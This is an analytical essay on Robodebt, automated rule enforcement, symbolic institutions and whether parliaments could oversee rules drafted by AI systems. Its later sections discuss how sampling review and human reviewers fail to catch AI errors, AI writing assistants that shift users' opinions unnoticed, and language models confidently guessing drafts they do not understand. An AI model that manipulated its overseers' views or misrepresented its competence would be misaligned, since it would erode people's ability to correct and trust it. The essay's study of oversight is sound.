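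An invented case with a simplified benefit shows what goes wrong. A student earns $1,300 a fortnight (all dollars here are Australian) for ten fortnights, or $13,000 in total. She then stops work, claims benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no earnings. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The system divides $13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight, including the 16 in which she earned nothing. By that calculation, she was overpaid $200 in each of those 16 fortnights, so the department demands $3,200 and might add a 10 percent penalty of $320, even though she owes nothing.

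Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned a steady $500 all year. But many people on benefits are students or casual workers whose pay goes up and down. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission notes that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A caseworker who phoned the student would probably have resolved the matter in a few minutes.

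From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the earlier pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 percent of the people the online system had dealt with.

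Officials replaced actual earnings with averages without a vote in Parliament. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 ministers received a memorandum saying that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that how income was assessed wouldn't change. The Royal Commission pointed out that a bill would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and that it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament. Parliament might well have refused to pass such a bill.

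The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people referred by the Royal Commission.

The scheme continued despite repeated warnings. By January 2017 newspapers had reported many obviously wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The department paused the online system that month, then resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that its rules matched the legislation. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everybody else's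 income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised.

Two people, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The government asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser on such questions, who said in September that averages alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop relying on averages alone.

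The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the debts. A first class action settlement collapsed when the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judge approved a new settlement of $548.5 million in June 2026. The scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily (2026). The budget package that contained it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

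### What would change with AI

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. It compared income figures and calculated averages. Anton van den Hengel, an AI professor, called it ordinary human decision-making "applied at scale" in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's statement *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023). An AI model that predicted whose pay was uneven might have spared some people. But the Act required evidence of what a person actually earned, and neither an average nor a prediction is evidence of that.

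The scheme's crudeness helped its opponents, because anyone who knew about the division could check it against the Act, and lawyers could explain in one sentence what was wrong. If a trained model had estimated each person's debt from hundreds of details about her life, opponents would have had no single step to challenge, and the department could have defended each estimate separately.

AI can also apply laws that older software couldn't handle. Bovens and Zouridis observed that computers are well suited to if-then rules but cope badly with laws that only list the interests an official should weigh. Dutch grants officials, for instance, had to judge whether a student's parents were unwilling to pay. To automate that judgment in ordinary software, a designer has to define "unwilling", perhaps as failing to answer two letters, and a member of parliament can read the definition and object to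 it. A language model could read the family's correspondence and give a verdict without anyone having defined the word. Neither the caseworker nor the designer would then exercise the discretion, and parliament would have no definition to review.

People affected by Robodebt couldn't easily see even its simple rules, because the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed publishing agencies' decision trees on the internet in 2002. The Commission also wanted managers to listen to frontline staff when designing a new program. When a machine replaces those staff, the department loses the people most likely to notice that a rule produces nonsense.

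### When everyone complies

Legislatures learn from disobedience too. A town council might set a limit of 20 miles per hour on a wide, empty road. Most drivers do 30, the police get tired of writing tickets, and a driver who does get one fights it in court and gets some sympathetic coverage in the local paper. The council reconsiders and raises the limit. If a control module in every car had enforced the limit, the council would have seen perfect compliance and might have concluded that the limit was a success.

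Unenforced rules, tolerated breaches and test cases all provide this kind of information. A test case is a lawsuit someone brings, or a charge they fight, to challenge the rule itself, and it often requires a person who has broken the rule. Günther quotes the legal scholar Mulligan, who argued in a 2008 article that perfect enforcement would make it harder for a society to gain "the momentum needed to bring about changes to unjust or unwise laws".

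One argument for strict enforcement is that people tolerate bad rules partly because officials seldom apply them, so applying them strictly may get them repealed faster. Robodebt gives this some support. When the department was handling 20,000 suspicious files a year, averaging was a minor practice that few outsiders had heard of. Once it sent 20,000 notices a week, the scheme became a national scandal within four months. But the scheme continued for almost three more years, so knowing that the rule was bad was evidently not enough to end it.

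Robodebt also worked by sending people demands, which they could show to a journalist or take to court. A system that prevents people from breaking a rule produces no such document. Drivers stuck at 20 on an empty road would still complain, and there are enough of them for a councillor to care. A small or unpopular group would lose more, because it can't win a vote and its best chance of changing a rule may be to break it and argue about it before a judge.

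Besides the lost information, Günther objects that nobody in the controlled car complies with the rule. A person complies when she understands a rule and acts on it although she could do otherwise, and in the car an automatic process has replaced the driver's decision. He worries that people who no longer have to judge what a rule requires will get worse at judging whether it is a good rule, and so lose a skill that citizens of a democracy need. Officials and soldiers also need this skill to be able to refuse an order.

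Günther offers no evidence that this decline happens, and it seems unlikely that one device would cause it. People don't appear to lose their opinions about theft because shops lock their doors. He has little objection to a chip that slows a car down or keeps a drunk driver from starting it, and is concerned instead with how many rules work this way.

Günther also warns that if machines enforce the rules, the rules no longer have to be the same for everyone. The law professors Casey and Niblett describe "microdirectives", instructions calculated for one person at one moment. Their example is a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The legislature would only set the aim of safe and smooth traffic. Günther argues that this moves lawmaking into the executive, which deals with individual circumstances, and isolates citizens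 from each other because nobody knows which instructions the neighbours get. A driver held to 51.2 can't easily tell whether she is being treated unfairly, and she may have nobody with the same limit to join with. The hundreds of thousands of Australians whose debts were calculated by averaging could at least discover that the same thing had happened to all of them.

### Bias, favour and the words of the statute

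Discretion lets an official make allowances for an unusual case, but it also lets him favour people he likes. Bovens and Zouridis point out that software can't look out of the window to see who came by car. They cite Groothuis and Svensson, who studied agencies comparable to the old Dutch grants office and found that decisions were legally much better when expert systems, programs that encode the rules, fully supported them. Most of the errors arose where the program covered only part of the decision and civil servants still relied on it too heavily. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. It suggests that adding a human to an automated process can be worse than either leaving the decision to the program or having officials do the work themselves.

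The literature review *Digital discretion* suggests that moving discretion from officials to computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. For example, a system may give an applicant the same answer as everyone else with her income, but be unable to detect that she is ill and has misunderstood the form.

Consistent enforcement could also give elected legislatures more power than they have now, which should appeal to anyone who wants parliament to decide things. When a parliament sets a speed limit of 50 today, the police may enforce it at 50 in one town and 60 in the next. Cameras and automatic fines would enforce it at 50 everywhere. Members who dislike the result could vote for 60 and see the change on the roads the next morning, without having to persuade thousands of officers to change their habits.

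All of this depends on the software doing what the statute requires. Australia's statute was clear and its enforcement was very consistent, but Robodebt enforced the averaging rule instead of the Act. Bovens and Zouridis would therefore treat writing the software as legislation, and let parliament check and correct it. They would also add hardship clauses, so that a person can ask an official to consider facts the system can't record. Robodebt's program was simple enough that a member of parliament who had seen the averaging formula in 2015 could have checked it against one casual worker's payslips.

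## Formal and real authority: when an institution becomes symbolic

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. Throughout Robodebt, for example, Australia's Parliament kept its legal right to stop the scheme, while officials went on averaging people's incomes. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, and someone can have it without any legal right to decide. A symbolic institution keeps its formal authority and its ceremonies but no longer affects which rules apply.

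An institution is symbolic under this definition if the same rules would still hold after its members were replaced by people who want something different, with nothing else changed. Counting its rejections isn't enough to tell, since ministers may hold back plans they expect to lose. An institution can also be symbolic on some subjects but not others. A parliament could automatically approve every pensions rule it receives and still decide whether the country goes to war.

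### A veto that nobody uses

The British monarch is the standard example of an institution that became symbolic. On 11 March 1708, Queen Anne sat in the House of Lords while clerks read out the titles of bills that both Houses had passed and announced her answers in old French. She approved eleven, but her answer to a bill on the militia of Scotland was "La Raine se avisera" (the Queen will think about it), a polite refusal. According to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 18*, she then told both Houses that a French fleet had sailed north from Dunkirk carrying the Pretender, a rival claimant to her throne. The journal gives no reason for the refusal, but with an invasion on its way, the government may well have had second thoughts about arming Scots.

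No British monarch has refused a bill since 1708. The monarch still has the right to refuse, but UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes the monarch's agreement as a formality.

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that Queen Victoria would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. The book also supplied the terms people still use for this situation. Its first chapter, *The Cabinet* (available from Standard Ebooks), divides old constitutions into dignified parts, which win people's reverence, and efficient parts, by which the constitution "in fact, works and rules". The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient one. Power could shift within such a constitution for generations without changing how it looked.

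The constitutional lawyer Adam Tomkins points out in *The Republican Monarchy Revisited* that the Queen could still legally veto any bill and that no court would hear a challenge. A convention, which is a binding rule of political behaviour that courts don't enforce, stopped her. Conventions grow out of habits that people have good reason to keep, so Anne can't have known that her veto would be the last. Nobody had to repeal the power, and nobody can say on what date it stopped being usable in practice.

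Monarchs went on exercising power long after they stopped using the veto. Bagehot held that George III was the real head of Lord North's government, which fought the American war because the king wanted it, although North hated the war. George never refused a bill, but he chose the ministers and used royal favours to buy much of the majority in Parliament. Counting his vetoes would therefore have missed the power he held in the 1770s.

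Disuse can weaken a power that nobody has abolished. When Victoria tried to appoint peers for life, the House of Lords refused to admit them, on the ground that the Crown had lost this power by not using it. In Standard Ebooks' *The Monarchy*, Bagehot guessed that she had a hundred other powers in the same doubtful condition. A ruler can also lose a dormant power by using it. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg declined to approve a bill legalising euthanasia, and parliament amended the constitution so that bills no longer needed his approval.

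Barber argues in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?* that dormant powers still matter because the possibility that a monarch will use one affects how other people behave. An unusual case can also force the monarch to choose. Some lawyers think that if a British prime minister advised the King to veto a bill that Parliament had passed, the King would have to follow the advice. Others think the convention governing royal assent exists to protect Parliament. The King would have to side with one view or the other. In ordinary times, though, a king with different opinions would sign the same laws.

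He would also sign many documents. George III used to read one class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him that this was nonsense because he couldn't understand them. For years Victoria had to sign every army officer's commission, and she fell thousands behind. Some officers received theirs years after they had left the army. The requirement delayed commissions but gave her no control over who became an officer.

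### Why approving without reading can make sense

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model in which a legislature can sensibly approve rules it hasn't read.

Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who investigates the options and recommends one. Here the principal is a legislature and the agent is whoever drafts its rules. Many rules are possible, and they all look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, although some would be disastrous. In the simplest version, only two are worth considering. The legislature's favourite is worth 1 to it, and the other is worth 0. The drafter also favours one of the two, which may or may not be the legislature's favourite.

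The legislature works out which rule is which with probability E, and E rises as its members study harder. If they succeed, they choose the rule they prefer, whatever the drafter recommends. Otherwise, they won't choose a rule blindly, because it might be disastrous.

The drafter separately works out the options with probability e, and then recommends the drafter's own favourite. A legislature that has learned nothing approves it. The recommended rule can't be worse than having no rule, and with probability a it is also the rule that the legislature would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole call a the congruence between the two sides. If neither side has learned anything, no rule passes and the legislature gets 0. On average, therefore, it gets

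E + (1 − E) × e × a,

minus whatever its own studying costs.

Suppose human drafters understand the options 50 percent of the time, the legislature understands them 60 percent of the time, and congruence is 0.9. The legislature gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.78. If an AI system that understands the options 95 percent of the time takes over the drafting, and members read less and understand the options only 10 percent of the time, the legislature gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.87. The numbers are invented, but they show that a legislature can go from making its own choice in 60 percent of cases to 10 percent and be better off, even before counting the time it saves.

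| | Human drafters | AI drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature understands the options (E) | 60% | 10% |
| Drafter understands the options (e) | 50% | 95% |
| Legislature's payoff if a = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Legislature's payoff if a = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Cases in which the legislature's own study changes the result, if a = 0.9 | 33% | 1.5% |

The last row is a better guide to influence than the first. When members understand a rule and choose it themselves, they often choose what an informed drafter would have given them anyway. Studying the rule changes the result only if the drafter didn't know the options or wanted something else. In these figures, the share of rules changed this way falls from one in three to about one in seventy.

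This can happen even when members are diligent. With the human drafters, understanding one more rule is worth 0.55 to the legislature on average, because otherwise it would probably have got nothing or the wrong rule. With the AI drafter it is worth about 0.15, so a member would reasonably spend free time on something else.

The arrangement goes wrong if congruence falls. At 0.5, the legislature that reads little gets 0.53, while the one with human drafters gets 0.70. Leaving aside the saved effort, switching to AI is better only if congruence is above about 0.76. Below that, members should go back to reading, but they can notice the fall only if they still study some rules picked at random. Out of a hundred such rules, they would disagree with an informed drafter about ten times at a congruence of 0.9 and fifty times at 0.5.

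Such a legislature is symbolic even if it likes nine-tenths of its laws, because members with the opposite wishes would have received the same laws. It is more than symbolic only if it can influence what the drafter favours. Aghion and Tirole take congruence as given but note that a principal may be able to raise it, for instance through recruitment, training or rules that limit the agent's options.

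The model also assumes that an agent who has learned nothing admits it. A language model may write a confident draft anyway, like the amendments citing nonexistent laws that staff found at the European Parliament. Suppose the AI drafter guesses in the 5 percent of cases that it doesn't understand, and the legislature approves the guess whenever it hasn't studied the matter. Guesses then become law in 4.5 percent of cases. If each such law does about twice as much harm as a good rule does good, they cancel the whole improvement from 0.78 to 0.87.

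AI weakens one argument for reviewing a drafter's work less closely. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him, so a boss who reviews less gets more initiative in return. A civil servant whose plans have been rejected by three ministers may well stop making good ones. A language model's competence doesn't depend on whether legislators accepted its last draft, so they could scrutinise its work as much as they liked without making its drafts worse, and would lose only their own time.

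### Losing a vote one understands

Members who understand every word of a proposal may still end up with a rule that few of them want. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses what happens when an agenda setter decides which proposal the others may accept or reject. If they reject it, the existing rule, or status quo, stays.

The possible rules lie on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means stricter duties for landlords. Each member prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 5, while the drafter wants 9. Whichever option the median member prefers gets a majority.

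Suppose the median member wants the rule set at 5, the present rule is 0, and members can't amend the drafter's proposal. If the drafter proposes 9, the median member votes for it, because 9 is four steps from her ideal and 0 is five. If the present rule is 4, only one step from her ideal, she will reject anything above 6, so the drafter has to settle for 6. If members can freely amend the text, they change it to 5 in both cases, because no other number can beat 5 in a vote.

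The drafter therefore does best when the existing rule is bad. That gives a minister a reason to let an old rule decay, or to introduce its replacement on the day it expires. Members already know everything in this model, so they need the power to amend, not better briefings. In Aghion and Tirole's model they need information instead, because a right to amend doesn't help members who can't tell a good amendment from a disastrous one.

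Members are only sometimes symbolic in this model. When the status quo is 4, they hold the drafter to 6, and if they had wanted 4 they would have kept it. But with a status quo of 0, the drafter gets 9 whether the median member wants 5, 6 or 7.

Rosenthal later warned against reading too much into these results, which he had helped produce. In *The Setter Model* (2012), he wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". To predict an outcome, one has to know what everyone wants, what the procedure allows, what voters know and whether they look ahead.

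The model above also gives the drafter only one proposal, and a drafter who can keep making new ones may do much better. Suppose three regions receive £3 million each and a ministry wants the money for itself. It first proposes £4 million each for regions A and B, nothing for C, and £1 million for itself. A and B vote in favour. It then proposes £5 million for A, nothing for B, £1 million for C and £3 million for itself, and A and C vote in favour. Finally it proposes nothing for A, £1 million for B, £2 million for C and £6 million for itself, and B and C vote in favour. Each proposal gave two regions more than they had before it, but all three end with less than their original £3 million.

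The regions in this example consider only the current vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that the setter can get her favourite outcome from any starting point even when voters look ahead. In their model, she makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. The proof requires a rich enough set of options, such as ways of dividing money. The landlord scale has only one dimension, so a drafter who had reached 6 would be stuck there.

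Until now, the work of preparing a new bill has limited how often anyone could try this. An AI system could work out which majority to assemble next and draft the bill overnight. A legislature could protect itself by limiting how many times a year it votes on the same subject, or by letting its own members propose the alternatives.

### What British MPs decide when they approve an instrument

Delegated legislation in Britain has features of both models. MPs can't amend statutory instruments, so the minister is the agenda setter. Members also know little about most of them. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and having several superiors among the conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate, and Parliament has all of these. It receives hundreds of instruments each year. An MP who spends a day studying one on animal feed does all the work herself, while 650 members and their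 constituents share the benefit. MPs also see instruments late in the process, like the thesis examiners in one of Aghion and Tirole's footnotes, who usually have to pass a thesis they first read when it is finished.

Both models therefore fit Parliament's record of rejecting about one instrument in 10,000. That record can't show whether the votes are a charade, though people often cite it as proof that they are. A parliament that holds ministers to 6 when they want 9 would also reject nothing, because a minister who knows what members will accept never proposes more.

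Better evidence would be instruments that ministers softened or dropped because they expected trouble, but most of those leave no public record. In one conspicuous case in 2015, the House of Lords voted to delay an instrument cutting tax credits for working families. The government protested that the Lords had exceeded their role, but abandoned the cuts a month later.

MPs have another reason to approve what ministers send them, since most MPs put those ministers in office. Bagehot thought the near fusion of the executive and the legislature was the constitution's "efficient secret". In his account, the House of Commons in effect chooses the Cabinet, a committee of people it trusts, and can dismiss it. He considered this choice the Commons' main job, ahead of legislating. Tomkins agrees, and says the government makes most laws through Parliament, rather than Parliament making them itself.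 In the first model's terms, MPs keep congruence high by choosing the agent.

If voters elected a different majority to Parliament, it would install different ministers, who would write different instruments, even if no MP ever read one. Parliament therefore affects delegated legislation, by the test of whether swapping its members would change the result, mainly through its choice of ministers. Its votes on individual instruments add little.

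AI could break this connection without any change in procedure. If ministers decide the content and a language model supplies the wording, MPs keep the influence they have now. But if ministers, too, start to sign whatever the system produces because it is usually right, a new majority would install new ministers who would sign the same instruments as the old ones. Parliament would still reject about one instrument in 10,000, and nobody could tell from its voting record that it had become symbolic.

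### Parliaments that almost never say no

Political scientists who study legislatures in one-party states have found that they have some influence, though they look symbolic from the outside. China's National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies, meets for a week or two each year and approves what the Communist Party puts in front of it. Its Standing Committee, a much smaller body, legislates between the annual meetings. In April 1999 the committee fell one vote short of passing an amendment to the highway law that would have allowed a fuel tax. The government had to resubmit it in October.

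Rory Truex's 2016 book *Making Autocracy Work* describes what Chinese deputies do as representation within bounds. They pass on what their constituents want on everyday matters and keep quiet about democratic reform. Edmund Malesky and Paul Schuler's 2010 article *Nodding or Needling* describes something similar in Vietnam's National Assembly. In the sessions where delegates question ministers, some pressed ministers on local problems and others barely took part, depending partly on who had nominated them and whether they did the job full-time.

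Much of this evidence concerns what delegates say, and it is harder to show that a rule changed because they said it. Still, a six-month delay to a fuel tax is more influence than a British monarch has had in recent times. The party decides which subjects are open to delegates, and they can't change those limits. It has a reason to listen on the open subjects, because delegates' complaints warn it of discontent before people protest. A government that already used AI to monitor citizens' complaints, spending and conversations might need those warnings less. If so, a parliament that had lost its power to AI systems could have less influence than Vietnam's.

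### Drafts that change what people want

Both formal models assume that members know what they want before they open the draft. Experiments with AI writing assistants suggest that a draft can change what they want.

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had moved in the same direction.

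Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues went further in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people on public questions such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's suggestions, and moved more than when people read similar arguments as fixed text. Most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias, and telling them about it beforehand or afterwards didn't remove the effect.

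None of these people was a legislator editing a bill. A member of parliament has firmer opinions on many subjects than a participant in an online study, and also has advisers, a party line and opponents eager to point out flaws in the text. The surveys also came straight after the writing, so they don't measure how long the shift lasts. The results are more worrying for subjects on which members have no settled view, which are the subjects of most delegated legislation.

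A small shift in the median member's preference could have a large effect on the rules. On the landlord scale, suppose the status quo is 4, the drafter wants 9, and working with the drafts moves the median member's ideal from 5 to 6. If members can amend the proposal, the result also moves from 5 to 6. If they can't, it moves from 6 to 8, because 8 is now as close to the median member's ideal as the existing rule is.

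Spot checks wouldn't reveal the change either. Members who examined a sample of rules would find they agreed with the drafter more often than before, and might conclude they could safely read even less. To detect the shift, a legislature would have to record what its members want before they see a draft. The tax committee that debated policy before anyone had written a bill did this, though for other reasons.

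### What a ceremonial parliament could still do

Bagehot argued that the symbolic parts of a government, which he called "dignified", are useful because a government has to win authority before it can use it, and these parts win it. In his words, "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." He thought most people found it hard to imagine a constitution or the play of parties, but anyone could understand a queen. He also saw the monarchy as a disguise that let the country's real rulers change without inattentive people noticing.

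Bagehot approved of the disguise because he thought most of the English were unfit to govern themselves. Few people would defend the monarchy that way now, and Tomkins concludes that none of Bagehot's arguments for it has held up. Tomkins says the monarchy leaves many Britons confused about the monarch's legal role, rather than making government easy to understand.

A parliament that had lost its power to AI systems might still do the job Bagehot gave the Queen. People might obey machine-written rules more readily if elected members had debated them in a familiar chamber. This would help to keep order, but it would also hide from voters that their votes had stopped mattering. The monarchy in Bagehot's day disguised a shift of power from an unelected king to ministers whom an elected chamber could dismiss, whereas a ceremonial parliament would disguise a shift of power away from the people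 voters had elected.

Barber considers what other purposes a head of state might serve. A monarch could contribute skill or break a deadlock, but inheriting a throne doesn't make anyone good at either. In his view, the best justification is that a monarch can be an exemplar, someone in whom people with very different opinions can all see what their country stands for. If the King praises the countryside, environmentalists hear a call to cut pollution, farmers hear thanks for their work, and hunters hear support for an old way of life. Barber thinks this justification is fragile because it fails when the throne passes to someone who can't fill that role.

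Parliaments aren't well suited to that role. A monarch unites people by staying out of the arguments that members of parliament have to win to get their seats. The item on Barber's list that best fits an elected body is the way it gets into office. An election gives each person an equal vote, and he thinks this has value even when the winner is bad at the job. But he values elections partly because they give each citizen the most political influence they can have while everyone else has the same amount. Votes for a symbolic parliament would all be equal because none of them would influence the rules.

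The last function Barber describes is that of scapegoat. A leader can absorb the blame for a country's failures and then leave, so that the state looks blameless. A ceremonial parliament could serve this function at every election. Voters angry about an AI-written rule would remove the members who voted for it, and their successors would vote for the same rule. Barber sees this danger in human government, where sacking one person lets everybody pretend that a systemic fault was a personal mistake.

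A ceremonial parliament could also give advice. Bagehot wrote that the monarch had three rights, to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and that a wise monarch would want no others. A king who had reigned for decades could remind a minister what happened when somebody tried the same policy fourteen years earlier. Tomkins asks what happens when the minister ignores the warning. Outsiders can't tell, because the monarch and minister meet in secret, whereas a parliament could at least issue its warnings in public.

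But it would lack the long memory of Bagehot's experienced king, because its members change at elections. An AI system could keep a record of every policy the government had tried, which would give it the same advantage over the members that the king had over his forgetful ministers.

Queen Victoria wanted to do more than advise her foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston. In a memorandum of complaint that the prime minister read out to the Commons, she required Palmerston to state exactly what she was approving, leave it unaltered once she had approved it, and send her drafts early enough for her to study them. A parliament that receives its rules from an AI system could sensibly ask for all of this. But Victoria also claimed the right to dismiss Palmerston if he changed a measure after she had approved it.

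## Whether the power to reject or withdraw AI-made rules is enough

A parliament that could vote down any rule an AI system wrote, and repeal the Act that let the system write rules, would have the rights that Queen Victoria claimed over Palmerston. It might hardly ever use either power, and whether it still governed would depend on what happened when it tried to use them.

The philosopher Philip Pettit compares this kind of control to riding with slack reins. The horse picks its own way, but the rider stays in control because he can pull the reins if it heads somewhere he doesn't want to go. This is virtual control, in which someone seldom intervenes but would do so successfully if things went against their wishes. Pettit meant the image as a warning that people whose master happens to leave them alone aren't free, because he could change his mind at any moment. In a parliament overseeing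 an AI system, though, the same power would be a safeguard. If members could always overrule the system, they would be in control even in years when they rejected nothing.

### The sovereign asleep

Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in 1642. He wrote that a democratic people could decide who should rule for it and roughly how, and then withdraw, just as a monarch might appoint a vizier and go to sleep. Tuck (2016) says in the *Preface* to his history of the idea that Hobbes did little with it, and that it really mattered to Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

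In *The Sleeping Sovereign*, Tuck quotes Rousseau telling the citizens of Geneva in 1764 that they were merchants and artisans, not Romans, Spartans or even Athenians, and were too busy with their own affairs to spend their days governing. So Rousseau separated two jobs that the ancient democracies had combined. The citizens together are the sovereign, and they vote on the fundamental laws. A government, which need not be democratic, does everything else, including deciding whether to go to war. On Tuck's reading, the citizen's main act is to vote, rather than to take part in the discussion beforehand.

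The best case for relying on a power of rejection treats parliament as the sovereign and AI systems as the government. A parliament that passed a few basic statutes and stepped in once a decade would then be doing what Rousseau asked of the Genevans. Rousseau wanted the sovereign to make the laws itself, but he would have counted many of the laws that modern legislatures pass as merely executive acts, as Martin Loughlin notes in his review of Tuck's book for the London Review of Books. A rule setting the size at which a website selling second-hand goods must start reporting to the tax office would surely be one of them.

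But Rousseau thought the people, as sovereign, had to keep watching their government. He told the Genevans that because they had less time to do this, they should set up their government so that its intrigues were easier to see. He also expected governments to keep the people from using their power. In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he describes rulers who stop people from assembling and then treat their silence as support. His example is the decemvirs, Roman officials first elected for a year, who tried to stay in power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. His remedy, in the chapter *The Same (Continued)*, was to hold regularly scheduled assemblies that needed no summons and that nobody could cancel or postpone.

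Loughlin asks how anyone maintains the will of a dormant sovereign, and whether a constitution is a machine so well calibrated that it can run by itself. Writing just before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, he refused to call the vote an awakening of the sovereign, because the government had timed it to manage a split in its own party. A parliament would be in a similar position if the AI system, or the ministry running it, decided which rule changes members heard about.

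### What the rider needs

To control AI-made rules through the power to reject or withdraw them, a parliament must notice a bad rule, understand what is wrong with it, have an alternative, act before the damage becomes permanent, and make officials and machines obey. Failing at any one of these steps leaves the rule in place, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If a parliament succeeded at each step 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would remove only about 59 percent of bad rules.

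In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar list from engineering and management theory. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with obstacles. They add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This could happen to a parliament that received more rules than it could keep up with. Its members would be unable to get the rules they wanted, even if the AI system had no aims of its own.

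### Ten thousand changes a month

Suppose AI systems make 10,000 rule changes a month. A parliamentary committee examines a random 2 percent of them and recognises the harm in 60 percent of the harmful ones it examines. Its chance of catching any particular harmful change is then 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2 percent. If there are n harmful changes, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.988ⁿ.

| Harmful changes | Chance of catching at least one |
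|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 300 | 97% |

By reading a sample of changes, the committee is likely to catch an error repeated across many rules but miss one that occurs only once. A hundred harmful changes in one month probably have something in common. If the AI system has misread the legal definition of a tenant, for example, the mistake will appear in many rules about rent, deposits and repairs. The committee will probably see it within a month and almost certainly within three, and someone can then search for the rest. But if the only harmful change is a licence condition that bankrupts one ferry company, the committee has a 98.8 percent chance of missing it. It would need to read 8,333 changes a month to have an even chance of catching it.

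The 70 percent is also too optimistic if the committee has blind spots. Suppose it always recognises some kinds of harm and never recognises others, and 60 percent of faults belong to the kinds it recognises. A fault that appears a hundred times a month then has only a 52 percent chance of being found in the first month, and the chance never rises above 60 percent, however long the committee keeps sampling. To find the remaining faults, the committee needs a member who would recognise them, such as someone who has rented a flat recently, rather than a bigger sample.

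Boredom also makes reviewers more likely to miss harmful changes. If a hundred of the 10,000 changes are harmful, the committee's 200 will contain about two. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Reading regulations is different from searching images, but a reader who has just approved 99 harmless rules also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

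Legislatures have mostly waited for complaints. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished police patrols, in which Congress itself looks for problems in the agencies, from fire alarms, in which it relies on citizens and interest groups to report them. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms. The bankrupt ferry company would certainly complain, so an alarm would catch the case that sampling misses. Alarms work less well when a rule costs a million people £3 each, or when the people a rule singles out can't tell that it has. If enforcement were perfect, as Günther fears, there would also be no lawbreakers whose cases draw attention to a bad rule.

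### Reviewers who accept what they see

The 60 percent in the example is based on the assumption that people who review a machine's work judge it for themselves. Many laws are based on the same assumption. Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps agencies justify systems they shouldn't be using. He would require an agency to show by experiment that its reviewers can catch errors before it relies on those reviewers.

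Experiments since then mostly support him. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Private firms make these decisions, but an official deciding on a grant does much the same work as a banker deciding on a loan.

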